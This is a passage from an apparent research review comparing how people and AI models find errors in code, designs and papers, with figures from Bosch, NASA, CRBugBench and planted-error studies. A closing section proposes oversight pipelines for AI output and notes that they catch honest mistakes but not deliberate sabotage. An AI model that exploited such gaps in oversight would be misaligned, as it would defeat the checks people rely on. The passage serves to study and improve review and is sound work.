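*An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) summarises attempts to repeat the result, which had mixed success. Another experiment with students and one with professional developers also favoured assigned tasks, but two more with students showed no advantage. The researchers who ran those two thought their students knew too little about the subject and had too many new things to learn at once. A later analysis of all five experiments favoured assigned tasks overall, though the size of the benefit was very uncertain.

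A badly chosen reading task may be worse than none. Cheng and Jeffery (1996) gave students tasks based on a system's inputs, outputs, files and inquiries, but unguided readers found more errors on average. Cheng and Jeffery thought differences in experience had biased the result.

Industrial data also suggest that checklists do little. Hatton (2008), in *Testing the value of checklists in code inspections*, analysed 308 inspections by professional engineers over three years and found no evidence that checklists significantly improved them. The engineers differed about tenfold in how many errors they found per hour, so the analysis could easily have missed a small benefit.

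Laitenberger and colleagues suggest several reasons why a checklist might not help. Its questions usually come from past errors, so they don't prompt reviewers to look for new kinds. It often asks too many questions and rarely explains how to answer them. It leaves no record of the reviewer's analysis, and it makes every reviewer check everything.

### Assigned perspectives at Bosch Telecom

In perspective-based reading, each reviewer reads the artifact from the viewpoint of someone who will use it. Basili and colleagues tried it on requirements documents at NASA, and on some of them it did better than the agency's usual method. Laitenberger and colleagues later tested it on code with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany.

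Each developer inspected two pieces of code, one with a checklist and one from an assigned perspective. Half of them started with the checklist and half with the perspective. The checklist had 27 questions on a single page, such as whether the code declared every variable before using it. The two perspectives were:

- a code analyst, who wrote a description of what each function did and compared it with the specification
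- a tester, who made up test cases, worked through the code by hand to see what it would produce, and compared that with the specification

The code ranged from 375 to 915 lines and contained 8 to 16 known errors. Most were planted, and were of the kind the company usually found in testing. The researchers paired each analyst with a tester at random and counted the errors that at least one of them had found before the two met. They ran the experiment three times, with 20 new developers and new code each time. The table gives the difference between the two methods in the share of errors found, calculated from the published statistics.

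| Run | Advantage of assigned perspectives | Probability of so large an advantage by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 points | 0.007 |
| First repeat | 9 points | 0.10 |
| Second repeat | 15 points | 0.02 |

On average, teams found 58 to 78 percent of the errors, depending on the run and the method. The advantage was significant in two of the three runs. Laitenberger and colleagues describe the combined effect as large, at 1.08 standard deviations, but their calculation accounts for how similarly each team performed on its two inspections. Compared with the ordinary spread between teams, the average advantage was about 0.76 standard deviations, which is still substantial.

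### Assigned perspectives on design documents

A second experiment compared the same methods on designs drawn in UML, a standard notation for software diagrams. Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection*, trained 18 practitioners, mostly programmers who had never taken part in an inspection. Working in teams of three, they inspected the designs of an online quiz (21 known errors) and a shop's sales system (19 known errors). When a team used perspectives, one member read as the designer, one as the tester and one as the programmer who would build the system.

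Teams found 58 percent of the errors with assigned perspectives and 43 percent with a checklist, a relative improvement of 35 percent. The researchers report 41 percent because they averaged the teams' individual improvements. Both figures are imprecise because there were only six teams.

Extra reading time doesn't explain the difference. Reading took 43 minutes per error with perspectives and 85 with the checklist. Even though the teams found more errors with perspectives, they apparently spent about a third less time reading in total. Laitenberger and colleagues had expected them to spend at least as long. The teams' meetings were also shorter with perspectives, at 13 minutes per error compared with 47.

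In both experiments, readers assigned a perspective differed from checklist readers in two ways. They had to do something with the artifact, and each did something different from their teammates, while checklist readers all answered the same questions. Different tasks could raise the total number of errors a team found even if no individual improved, because teammates would tend to miss different errors. The researchers expected the benefit to appear mainly at the team level. Separating the two effects would require another set of teams in which everyone performed the same task with the artifact.

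The checklist itself may also have affected the results. The researchers found no existing checklist for UML designs, so they wrote their own, and they had also written the guidelines for reading by perspective. A team that had improved its checklist over several years might have done better with it. Most readers using the checklist ticked nearly every question, but the researchers couldn't tell whether they had made the checks. When readers used perspectives, the researchers could look at what they had written down.

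### Reading tasks for models

Some of the model experiments described earlier changed the reviewer's task but not the artifact. In one, Tyen and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a verdict on every step, like a checklist that repeats one question for each line. On the bracket puzzles, GPT-4 located more mistakes this way than when it judged the whole trace at once, but it also raised far more false alarms.

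The experiment by Srivatsa and colleagues is closer to an assigned task, because the models rewrote a student's solution before naming its first error. Rewriting helped most of the models, but not the one that often did it incorrectly. Laitenberger's testers ran a similar risk, since a reviewer who makes a mistake while working through a test by hand may miss a real error or report one that doesn't exist.

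Coding agents already do much of what the tester's perspective requires. In the study by Cuadron and Gupta, however, the tests that the reviewing models wrote rarely distinguished correct code from incorrect code. Those models had only the latest request to work from, whereas the testers at Bosch had a specification that the researchers treated as free of errors. Giving a reviewer a task helps only if the reviewer has enough material to complete it.

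None of these experiments compared an open prompt, a checklist and an assigned task on the same known errors, so they can't show which is best for a model. Such a test would need fairly few resources. The same model could review each artifact in a new session under each kind of instruction, with the same compute limit, and the researchers could measure recall and false alarms. To learn whether the benefit comes from doing a task or from dividing the tasks, they could compare several sessions that all do the same task with several that each do a different one.

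Many developers give a reviewing model a role, such as "You are an experienced software tester." The instructions at Bosch began with an introduction to the tester's interests, then explained step by step what to extract from the code, and ended with questions to answer from the result. A prompt that only names a role supplies just part of that introduction. The experiments with people never tested the introduction alone, so they provide no evidence that it helps much.

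The benefits may also differ because people and models fail in different ways. Active tasks are partly meant to stop people from skimming. A model processes the whole text anyway, although that doesn't mean it checks every claim. Like a hurried reader, it can answer yes to every question on a checklist. Parnas and Weiss's way of asking would at least make its answers easier to verify. If the model has to say which line of a specification justifies a function, a program can confirm that the line exists, and a person can judge whether it is relevant.

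### A checklist written by the model family under review

*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude models wrote a set of instructions, wrote the review checklist and carried out the review. The instructions, 7,152 lines in eight files, were for seven AI agents that process a company's list of software tasks. The agents pass data to one another, so a change to one file can make another wrong.

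The checklist covered seven topics, including version numbers, labels, contradictions within a file, and whether the agents agreed on the names of the data fields they exchanged. Claude reviewed the files in new sessions over nine rounds, with fixes after each round, and found 51 errors in total.

| Round | Files read together | Errors found | Errors in data passed between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
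| 1 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1–2 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 2–3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2–3 | 8 | 1 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows that a checklist question is of limited use without a way to answer it. In round 8, Claude found that one agent wrote a field called "priority_score" while the next agent expected "fix_priority", so the second agent might have sorted its tasks wrongly without any warning. No reviewer could have found this mismatch by reading one file at a time, whatever the checklist asked. Claude found all five errors of this kind only after it began reading files together.

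Reading all the files together was not enough to find every error either. In round 6, Claude had all eight files and reported one error, but the next two rounds found five more. The fix made after round 6 could have introduced some of these, and round 7 also covered examples and records of past changes that round 6 may have treated less thoroughly. Even so, round 6 probably missed several errors that were already there. The audit ended after a single round with no findings, which is weak evidence that no errors remained. Calboreanu recommends waiting for two such rounds in a row.

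Fixes also caused new errors. Removing an outdated setting after round 5 made an entry in one file's change history wrong, which Claude caught in round 6. Because the files, the method and the amount of text per session all changed during the audit, the falling counts don't show how well the checklist worked. Calboreanu did not run an open review of the same files, or a single review of all eight files at the start, so nobody knows how many of the 51 errors a simpler method would have found.

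### Four companies' models with one checklist

To test whether Claude shares blind spots with the model that wrote the instructions, Calboreanu built an artificial specification of about 114 lines in four files and planted five errors in it. Models from four companies reviewed it three times each, using the final version of the checklist.

| Model | Planted errors found, average of three runs | Recall | Other findings per run |
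|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.00 of 5 | 100% | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.00 of 5 | 100% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.67 of 5 | 93% | 1.33 |
| Grok 4.3 | 4.00 of 5 | 80% | 0 |

The other findings were mostly real inconsistencies that nobody had planted, so the true number of false alarms was even lower. In all three runs, Grok missed the same outdated reference, which the other models always found. Claude once missed a mismatch between two files. A smaller Gemini model missed that mismatch every time in a trial run, so a checklist doesn't remove the difference between strong and weak reviewers.

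Recall was much higher here than in Song's experiment, where models with a general review prompt found between 20 and 40 percent of the planted errors. The difference should not be credited to the checklist, because Song used other kinds of artifact and error. Calboreanu's specification was also very short, and its planted errors came from categories developed in the earlier audit, which the checklist had been built around, so the checklist would be expected to do well on them.

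Calboreanu considers the result direct evidence against shared blind spots on this small specification, because the other companies' models found nearly the same errors as Claude and caught what it missed. But the worry about using one model family throughout is that Claude would overlook its own errors that another model would notice. The one error Claude missed fits that pattern, since the three other models found it every time. A single miss is too little evidence to support the worry, but the result doesn't count against it either.

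The experiment also leaves out the main danger of letting one model family write both the work and the checklist. If Claude misunderstood how two agents should cooperate, it might write the wrong instruction and also omit the issue from its checklist. That checklist would then direct GPT-5.5 to the topics Claude had covered. Parnas and Weiss's designers had the same problem with their own questionnaires, which is why they also asked for reviews of the whole design. For models, the equivalent would be having another company's model review the work before it sees the checklist.

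## Review speed and the size of the change

Human reviewers who read more slowly tend to find a larger share of the errors, but no study has found a speed at which review suddenly stops working. Part of this difference may exist because people read easy material faster. Models have no reading speed in the same sense, but they miss more errors in large changes and find more when developers let them reason for longer.

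### Fagan's speeds

Fagan gave typical speeds for inspecting systems software, such as parts of an operating system. Reviewers prepared at about 125 lines of code an hour, and the team then covered about 150 an hour in the meeting. For designs, the figures were 100 and 130. He limited meetings to two hours because after that most teams found fewer errors until they had done something else for a while.

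He meant these speeds for planning, called them conservative and expected projects to replace them with figures from their own records. In the Aetna inspections described earlier, the team covered 539 lines of code an hour in the meeting, more than three times as fast, and the inspections still found 82 percent of the known errors. Business programs are probably easier to read than operating systems, so a sensible speed for one may be wrong for the other.

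In later guidance, typical speeds became upper limits. Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, gives the limits for code as 200 lines an hour in preparation and 250 in the meeting. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988), a Bell Labs paper, used several hundred inspections to relate effort per thousand lines to the inspection's effectiveness, and derived similar guidelines from the result.

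### Personal reviews at different speeds

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, tested the limit of 200 lines an hour on two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, from the Personal Software Process, the training in self-review described earlier. Review speed made a significant difference even after they controlled for each developer's ability and other features of the process. At 200 lines an hour or slower, developers found nearly two-thirds of the errors in design reviews and more than half in code reviews.

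Paulk's earlier dissertation used the same kind of data and also reports results for faster reviews. The table shows the average share of known errors found, after Paulk removed the most influential outliers.

| Review | Faster than 200 lines an hour | 200 lines an hour or slower |
|---|---|---|
| Design, programs in C | 48% | 67% |
| Design, programs in C++ | 50% | 60% |
| Code, programs in C | 42% | 53% |
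| Code, programs in C++ | 44% | 55% |

The difference for C++ designs narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), and the other three were significant.

Paulk also measured speed as hours per thousand lines, so 200 lines an hour becomes 5 hours and 400 becomes 2.5. The model included the programmer's ability, the program's size and the time spent writing it. In code reviews, each extra hour per thousand lines was associated with an increase in recall of 2 to 4 percentage points. Slowing down from 400 to 200 lines an hour would therefore correspond to an increase of 5 to 10 points.

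But together the four factors explained only about 8 to 10 percent of the variation in code reviews and less than 5 percent in design reviews. Paulk found no clear point at which recall improved sharply, so the data gave no specific support for the 200-line limit that inspection guides already recommended.

Paulk also examined 162 team inspections from a project that had maintained a high-reliability system for years under strict procedures. Inspections faster than 250 lines an hour found 72 percent of the known errors, and slower ones found 61 percent. The difference could be due to chance, but it does not support the limit.

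### Errors per line and the share of errors found

Many studies of speed don't know how many errors a piece of code contained, so they count the errors found per thousand lines. That figure is a product:

errors found per line = errors present per line × share found.

Suppose one reviewer reads 300 lines of simple definitions at 600 lines an hour and finds all three errors. Another reads 300 lines of intricate code at 150 lines an hour and finds 9 of 15. The slower reviewer found more errors per thousand lines (30, compared with 10) but a smaller share of the errors present.

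This problem affects the best-known modern limits, which come from a study of Cisco by Smart Bear, the vendor of the review software Cisco used. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarizes it. Over ten months, 50 developers did 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines, and the software recorded the time spent, the number of lines and the errors found. Reviewers found far fewer errors per line in reviews of more than 200 lines, and also found fewer when they read faster. The article recommends at most 200 to 400 lines per review and 300 to 500 lines an hour. It concludes that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

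The article treats a low number of errors per line as a sign of poor review, except in one case. In about 15 percent of the reviews, the code's author had added explanatory notes beforehand, and the reviewers found hardly any errors. Smart Bear considered whether the authors had found their own errors while writing the notes or the notes had stopped reviewers from thinking for themselves. After examining 300 of these reviews, it concluded that the authors had found their own errors. Fast reviews may also find few errors because the code is cleaner, and a large change may have few errors per line because it contains long stretches of simple or repetitive code.

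Kemerer and Paulk avoided this problem by measuring the share of known errors found and controlling for ability. But programmers who review their own code also fix errors during the review, and the logged time includes those fixes. Someone who reads 100 lines in 30 minutes has a speed of 200 lines an hour. If they find four coding errors and spend 1.9 minutes correcting each, the average in the logs described earlier, their recorded speed falls to about 160. A slow review can therefore be a result of finding errors as well as a cause. Only an experiment that assigned reading speeds at random could separate the two effects, and none of these studies did that.

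### NASA's records

Kelly, Sherif and Hops (1990), in *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, studied 203 inspections at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, most of them of documents and only 34 of code. The more pages an inspection covered, the fewer errors inspectors found per page. The researchers described this as an effect of pace, but their chart shows the number of pages. Meetings could last no more than two hours, so a team with more pages usually had to go faster, and the chart can't separate the effect of speed from that of quantity. The type of document could also matter, since requirements contained many more errors per page than code.

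*Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) draws on records of 2,529 inspections from 81 NASA projects, although only some of the records were complete enough for each comparison. Before 1995, inspections that kept to the recommended number of pages an hour found an average of 15.6 errors, compared with 7.4 for the others. From 1995 on, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, not a significant difference. An earlier version of the analysis had found a benefit in the newer data too, but it disappeared when the researchers discovered that some NASA centres had recorded the total hours of everyone at a meeting as the meeting's length.

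In the combined data, inspections at the recommended speed found more errors per page but fewer per hour of work, so the choice of speed depends on how much finding an extra error is worth to the project. Inspections that broke the two-hour limit found more errors than those that kept to it, 23.6 compared with 7.1. Fagan's advice about tired teams could still be right, because longer meetings may cover more material, and some of the long ones may have been several meetings recorded as one.

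The evidence from people supports reading slowly when missed errors would have serious consequences, but it doesn't support a universal limit. The size of a change is also a weak guide to risk on its own. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) compared the number of files in a proposed change with whether a bug was later found. Bug rates were above 60 percent for changes to two or three files, 35.1 percent for ten files, and above 59 percent for more than 20. Overall, the correlation between size and later bugs was only 0.017.

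### What speed means for a model

A review speed in lines per hour combines the size of the change, the time spent and the number of readings. A reviewer who spends two hours on 400 lines has the same speed as one who spends an hour on 200, but has twice as much to keep in mind. Reading the 200 lines twice in that hour also gives the same overall speed, but the reviewer gets a second chance to notice each error.

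With a model, a developer can control these quantities separately:

- the amount of material the model gets at once
- the computing effort, which depends on how long the model reasons and how much it investigates
- the number of passes, meaning separate reviews of the same material

The time on the clock matters much less, because faster hardware can produce the same review sooner.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that the amount of material is the main predictor of how well models review code. Five models had F1 scores of 75 to 85 percent on artificial examples but only 0.7 to 6.6 percent on real changes, which were about 20 times larger. Models did best on changes of 10 to 50 lines, and the paper recommends dividing large changes into single functions or smaller pieces.

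The real changes also differed in other ways, including irrelevant formatting and interactions between files. To isolate the effect of size, the paper pooled the artificial and real changes and grouped them by length. Since the real ones were much longer, most of the small changes were presumably artificial and most of the large ones real. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the collapse was due to size.

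### CRBugBench

A larger test used only real changes and separated the effect of size from those of several other factors. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built CRBugBench, a collection of 1,800 review tasks, each containing a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. The collection drew 1,000 tasks from 98 public GitHub projects and 800 from two very large private code collections at one company. A "lights-off" factory runs in the dark because nobody works there. In software, this would mean that AI both writes and reviews the code.

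Half of the public tasks contain a bug that a human reviewer noticed before the project accepted the change. The researchers searched 1.4 million review discussions for comments that had led to a fix, took a sample, and had a language model remove comments that weren't about bugs, such as those about style.

The other half contain a bug that people discovered only after the project had accepted the change. To find where each bug came from, the researchers worked backwards:

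1. They found a later change that fixed a reported bug.
2. They listed the lines that the fix had altered or deleted.
3. They looked up which earlier change had last touched each of those lines.
4. They treated the change responsible for the largest share of the lines as the likely cause.
5. A language model checked whether that change had really introduced the bug.

The last step was necessary because someone who only tidies a line becomes the last person to have touched it. The method can't trace a bug whose fix only adds new lines, since there is no old line to look up, so bugs caused by leaving something out are probably underrepresented in this half. In a sample of 40 bugs from the finished process, the researchers judged 37 to be real and detectable by a reviewer.

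The reviewing agent received the proposed change, its description and a copy of the whole project as it stood at the time. It could search the files and run code, but nobody told it that the change contained a bug. It wrote a list of findings in order of severity. Three language models judged whether any of the first five findings described the known bug.

### From 47.7 to 71.9 percent

On the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 47.7 percent of the known bugs and Claude Opus 5, released about five months later, found 71.9 percent. The table gives averages over the two kinds of bug, calculated from the published results.

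| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bug described in the first finding | 36.2% | 42.3% |
| In the first three findings | 46.9% | 63.3% |
| In the first five findings | 47.7% | 71.9% |
| Findings per review | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| Cost per review | $1.22 | $2.97 |

Opus 5 leads Opus 4.6 by 24 points when the first five findings count, but by only 6 when just the first one does. Opus 4.6 usually reported only two or three problems, while Opus 5 investigated for longer and cost more than twice as much. Opus 5 may well be better at finding bugs, but part of its lead comes from doing more work and reporting more suspected bugs.

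CRBugBench doesn't count false alarms, so the extra findings don't lower the score. A developer who had to check them might see less of an improvement. Some of the findings would be real bugs that nobody had recorded, but the data can't show how many.

The agents' results were up to 25.5 percent lower on the private code. The private tasks can't have been in the models' training data, whereas some of the public bugs and their fixes may have been. The private bugs also more often required knowledge of the rest of the project.

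### Large changes, mixed changes and hidden bugs

Yang and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each feature of a task affected the chance of finding the bug, with the other features held constant. They reported the effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 60 percent chance means odds of 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5.

For larger changes, the odds ratio was 0.591. If an agent has a 60 percent chance of finding a bug in one change, the odds in a larger but otherwise similar change are

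1.5 × 0.591 = 0.89,

which is a chance of about 47 percent. "Larger" here means one standard deviation more changed lines on a logarithmic scale. The effect therefore belongs to multiplying the size by a certain factor, and adding 100 lines matters much more to a small change than to a large one.

Mixed changes were also harder. Each additional kind of material in a change, such as tests or configuration files alongside the program, had an odds ratio of 0.795, which would lower the same 60 percent chance to about 54 percent. Successful open-source projects had adopted a rule against such changes for human reviewers long before. Rigby, German and colleagues (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, examined the policies of 25 such projects and reported that contributions must be small, independent and complete. For example, a programmer should not fix a bug and correct the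 indentation of a large section of code in the same change.

Whether the bug was visible in the change itself had a bigger effect than either. The odds ratio for visible bugs was 2.621, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of finding a hidden bug would have about a 72 percent chance of finding a comparable visible one. Only 46.1 percent of the public tasks and 22.8 percent of the private ones had a visible bug. This difference explained a fifth of the gap between the public and private results. The size of the whole project made no significant difference.

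These are associations, and large changes may differ from small ones in ways the regression left out. Each task is also scored on only one known bug. A large change probably contains other problems, and an agent that reports some of those may stop before it reaches the one that counts.

In most of the failures, the agent had opened the file with the bug. Agents opened that file in 95.6 percent of runs and reported a problem in it in 80.2 percent, but they identified the actual bug in only 56.2 percent. In one task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the author's description both stated what it was supposed to do. Smart Bear had worried that authors' notes would affect human reviewers in this way, but concluded that they mostly didn't.

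### What more effort bought

The researchers also varied how much work the agents did. The table compares each model with its starting point, showing the change in the share of known bugs found among the first five findings and the relative cost. Apart from the first two rows and the 4.7-point result, the averages and cost ratios come from the published figures for each kind of bug.

| Model | What changed | Gain in points | Cost |
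|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Reasoning effort raised from low to maximum | 21 (from 36% to 57%) | 23.2 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt asking for comprehensive findings | 5.8 | 1.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same prompt | 5.3 | 0.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Second agent improves the first review | 2.2 | 2.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Three separate reviews merged | 3.5 | 3.6 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Five separate reviews merged | 4.7 | 5.55 times |
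| GPT-5.6 Sol | One agent directs several others | 1.2 | 3.6 times |

More reasoning produced by far the largest gain, but that gain was measured from the lowest reasoning setting of Luna, a cheap model. At the setting used in the main model comparison, Luna already found about 56 percent of the errors, and raising the setting to the maximum added only about one percentage point.

Changing the prompt gave the largest improvement relative to the resources used. The standard prompt told the agent to report only important problems, and the new one asked for a comprehensive list in order of severity. Sol took in less text under the new prompt but reported more bugs, which suggests that it had already been noticing some of them and leaving them out, and that the prompt changed what it reported more than how carefully it read. For Opus 5, which already wrote long lists, the new prompt made almost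 no difference to the first five findings.

The table leaves out the time people spend checking the longer lists. With the new prompt, Sol produced about 150 more findings per 100 reviews but caught only about seven more of the known bugs. If most of the other extra findings were false alarms, the time spent checking them could easily cost more than the computing.

Repeating the review found few additional bugs. One Sol review found about 57 percent of the known bugs. By the coverage formula, five independent reviews with that recall would together find almost 99 percent, but the merged list contained only 62 percent. The agent that merged the reviews may have discarded some correct findings, but the separate reviews must also have missed many of the same bugs. Merging reviews from three different models improved recall no more than merging three from Sol.

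### Results for people and agents together

The researchers report that people alone found 50 percent of the bugs, and that people and Opus 5 together found 82.1 percent. The 50 percent figure follows from how the bugs were chosen, since reviewers had caught half of them and missed the other half, so it doesn't measure human ability.

The second figure follows from the first. People had found all of the first half, and Opus 5 found 64.2 percent of the other half:

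50 + 0.5 × 64.2 = 82.1 percent.

If human reviewers had really caught 80 percent of the bugs, the same agent would have raised the total to about 93 percent. The more informative results are that Opus 5 found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had let through and missed about a fifth of those they had caught. The comparison leaves out any bugs that neither reviewers nor users found.

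### No speed limit for models

Opus 5 took an average of 9.8 minutes per review, and the median change was 189 lines long. That is roughly 1,150 lines an hour, so fast that Smart Bear would have concluded a human reviewer wasn't looking at the code. A limit on lines per hour therefore makes no sense for a model.

A limit on the amount of material is more plausible, but the evidence doesn't show what that limit is. The regression assumed that the odds of finding a bug change smoothly with size, so it could not have shown a sudden drop at, say, 400 lines. The preference for 10 to 50 lines in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* is probably due to the artificial examples as well as their length. Developers have reason to prefer smaller changes, but no particular size is yet known to be safe.

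A programmer who submits two unrelated repairs separately gives the reviewer less to consider each time, and each repair is still complete. But cutting one change into pieces and showing the model each piece alone can remove information it needs, since more than half of the public bugs were not visible even in the whole change. In Calboreanu's audit, Claude found the mismatches between agents only after it began reading several files together.

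Researchers could measure the effect of size directly by giving a model the same faulty changes once whole and once in parts, with the rest of the project available both times. They would have to keep the total amount of computing equal, because otherwise the model would also reason more and make more passes when the changes were divided.

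## Review designs for AI oversight pipelines

An oversight pipeline is a fixed sequence of checks, by models, tools and people, that AI output goes through before anyone uses it. Experiments on people or models give some support to eight design choices, each with its own drawbacks and way of failing. Inspection research assumes that authors do not hide their errors, so these designs are suited to catching honest mistakes rather than deliberate sabotage.

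### Eight designs and their costs

Fagan's inspection teams reported errors and left the repairs for later. A pipeline can do the same by having a reviewer list errors and a separate step decide which ones to fix. When Xiang and colleagues combined the two jobs, GPT-5.5 broke more of Claude's programs than it repaired. The separation fails if the fixer accepts every report, because each false alarm then leads to a needless change. It also adds a step and takes the time of whoever sorts the reports.

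Reviewing in a fresh session removes the conversation that may have misled the author. GPT-5 judged its own patches better this way, and several models identified a wrong claim more often when it appeared under a different label. The session takes little compute because the reviewer reads only the artifact. The review is likely to fail when the reviewer doesn't know what the user asked for in an earlier message, so somebody has to write down the requirements and supply them.

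When a second model reviews the work, its ability probably matters more than how different it is from the first. Song's pairing of Claude and GPT-5.4 found more planted errors than two Claude reviews, but GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer. A weaker model adds false alarms, and even a strong one may share the first model's misconceptions. A second model also adds at least one more review, and it may cost less to have the stronger model do the work in the first place.

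If a pipeline uses several reviewers, each should list the errors it finds before seeing the others' lists. People in McCarthy and colleagues' experiment found more new errors by searching alone a second time than by meeting, and models often abandon right answers when all the others disagree. But pooling the lists keeps every reviewer's false alarms, and the cost rises with each review. In CRBugBench, merging five reviews by one model found few additional bugs.

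Reviewers can also work on different tasks. At Bosch Telecom, teams with assigned perspectives found more errors than teams with a checklist. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence for models from AAAI-26, a large AI conference that gave every paper in the full review phase of its main track one AI review. The review system looks in turn for problems with a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, then drafts a review, criticizes the draft and revises it. The researchers planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference and compared the system with a single prompt asking for a review.

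| Kind of error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the stage assigned to it | In the final review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35.3% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 52.0% | 56.7% |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 26.0% | 53.3% | 44.8% |
| All | 42.9% | 61.4% | 63.9% |

Each stage found more errors of the kind it was assigned to find than any other stage did. But the staged system also did much more work on each paper than the single prompt, so its results can't be attributed to the assigned tasks alone. The last steps lost some errors. The significance stage identified 82 of the 154 planted significance problems, but the final review mentioned only 69. It would be safer to keep each stage's own list.

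CRBugBench found that agents miss more bugs in large changes, so it helps to review work in small units. However, reviewing units separately can miss errors in how they fit together, like the mismatched field names in Calboreanu's audit. Dividing the work also means paying for more reviews.

Tests and proof checkers don't depend on a reader's attention. A test compares a program's result with an expected one, and a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents built on two models which tests had failed, the agents repaired nearly half of their failures in one attempt. But these tools check only what somebody has written down, and Myers warned that a misread requirement ends up in the test too. Good tests take time to write, and stating a requirement precisely enough for a proof checker usually takes longer.

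A human reviewer can judge whether the work is what people need, which a test can't do. People are also the most expensive part of a pipeline. In OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to review each short piece of code. The likely failure is that people check only the problems an AI reviewer lists.

### Planting known errors

Whoever runs a pipeline needs to know how many errors get through it. One way to estimate this is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers report. Suppose a team plants 20 errors in a program, and reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the 30 are about three-quarters of the real errors, so the program had about 40 and about 10 remain.

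Mills proposed planting errors as a software testing method in 1972, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001). The paper also reports the main objection, made by Musa and colleagues in 1984, that planted errors are much easier to find than real ones. OpenAI's researchers found the opposite. Their contractors planted bugs, checking that an AI critic sometimes missed them, and people found these harder to spot than a comparison set of natural bugs. But a person had already caught every bug in the comparison set, so it contained none of the hardest ones. Planting can therefore bias an estimate in either direction, depending on who plants the errors and how.

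Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, needed several attempts to plant errors that were hard enough, because the first set was too easy for current models. The final set has ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. Some errors alter the text, and others delete something a reader needs, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. The table gives some of the results. Refine.ink and Reviewer3 are commercial review services.

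| Reviewer | Planted errors found (of 100) | Total findings | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | by subscription |

All the general-purpose models together found 91 errors, and adding the two services raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times found nothing new. As Litvak argues, this strongly supports pooling different models, but the models still missed many of the same errors. The nine general-purpose entries in the full results all missed the same nine errors in every 100. If they had missed errors independently, all nine would have missed the same error only about once in 2,000 cases.

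The seven errors that no system found were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reader would ask about the omission, because leaving out some measures can make a chance result look real.

The pooled result also has a drawback, because the nine entries produced more than 3,200 findings before anyone removed duplicates, or about 320 per paper, and Litvak did not check how many were right.

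Planted errors need checking. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted errors in 74 papers from eight fields. When the researchers examined 40 of them by hand, they judged 33 to be real errors, five ambiguous and two not errors. A perfect reviewer might therefore report only about 83 percent of such a set. The best system in the study found 71.6 percent, so it may be closer to the highest achievable score than it appears.

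### Estimating the total from two reviews

Another method uses two reviewers who work separately, and it needs no planted errors. Biologists use it to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch more and see how many are marked. In a review, an error that both reviewers find is like an animal caught twice.

Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors and another finds 24, with 12 in common. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40 percent. If the second reviewer also found 40 percent of all the errors, the total is

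30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60.

Together they found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different errors, so about 18 remain.

Shared blind spots make this estimate too low. If the artifact also contains 40 errors that neither reviewer can recognize, the two lists and the estimate of 60 stay the same, but the true total is 100 and 58 errors remain. Partial blind spots can also make the estimate too low. In the first run of Song's experiment, Claude found 56 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The formula gives a total of about 102, which would leave 17 unfound, but Song had planted 150, so 65 remained.

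False alarms and differences in the reviewers' tasks also push the estimate up. If six findings on each of the first two lists were false alarms that the other reviewer didn't share, the true lists would have 24 and 18 errors, and the estimate would fall from 60 to 36. Somebody therefore has to remove the false alarms before calculating the estimate. Reviewers with different tasks find fewer of the same errors than independent reviewers would. In the earlier example, two reviewers each found half of 100 errors but had trouble with different ones, so they had only nine in common, and the formula would give a total of 278.

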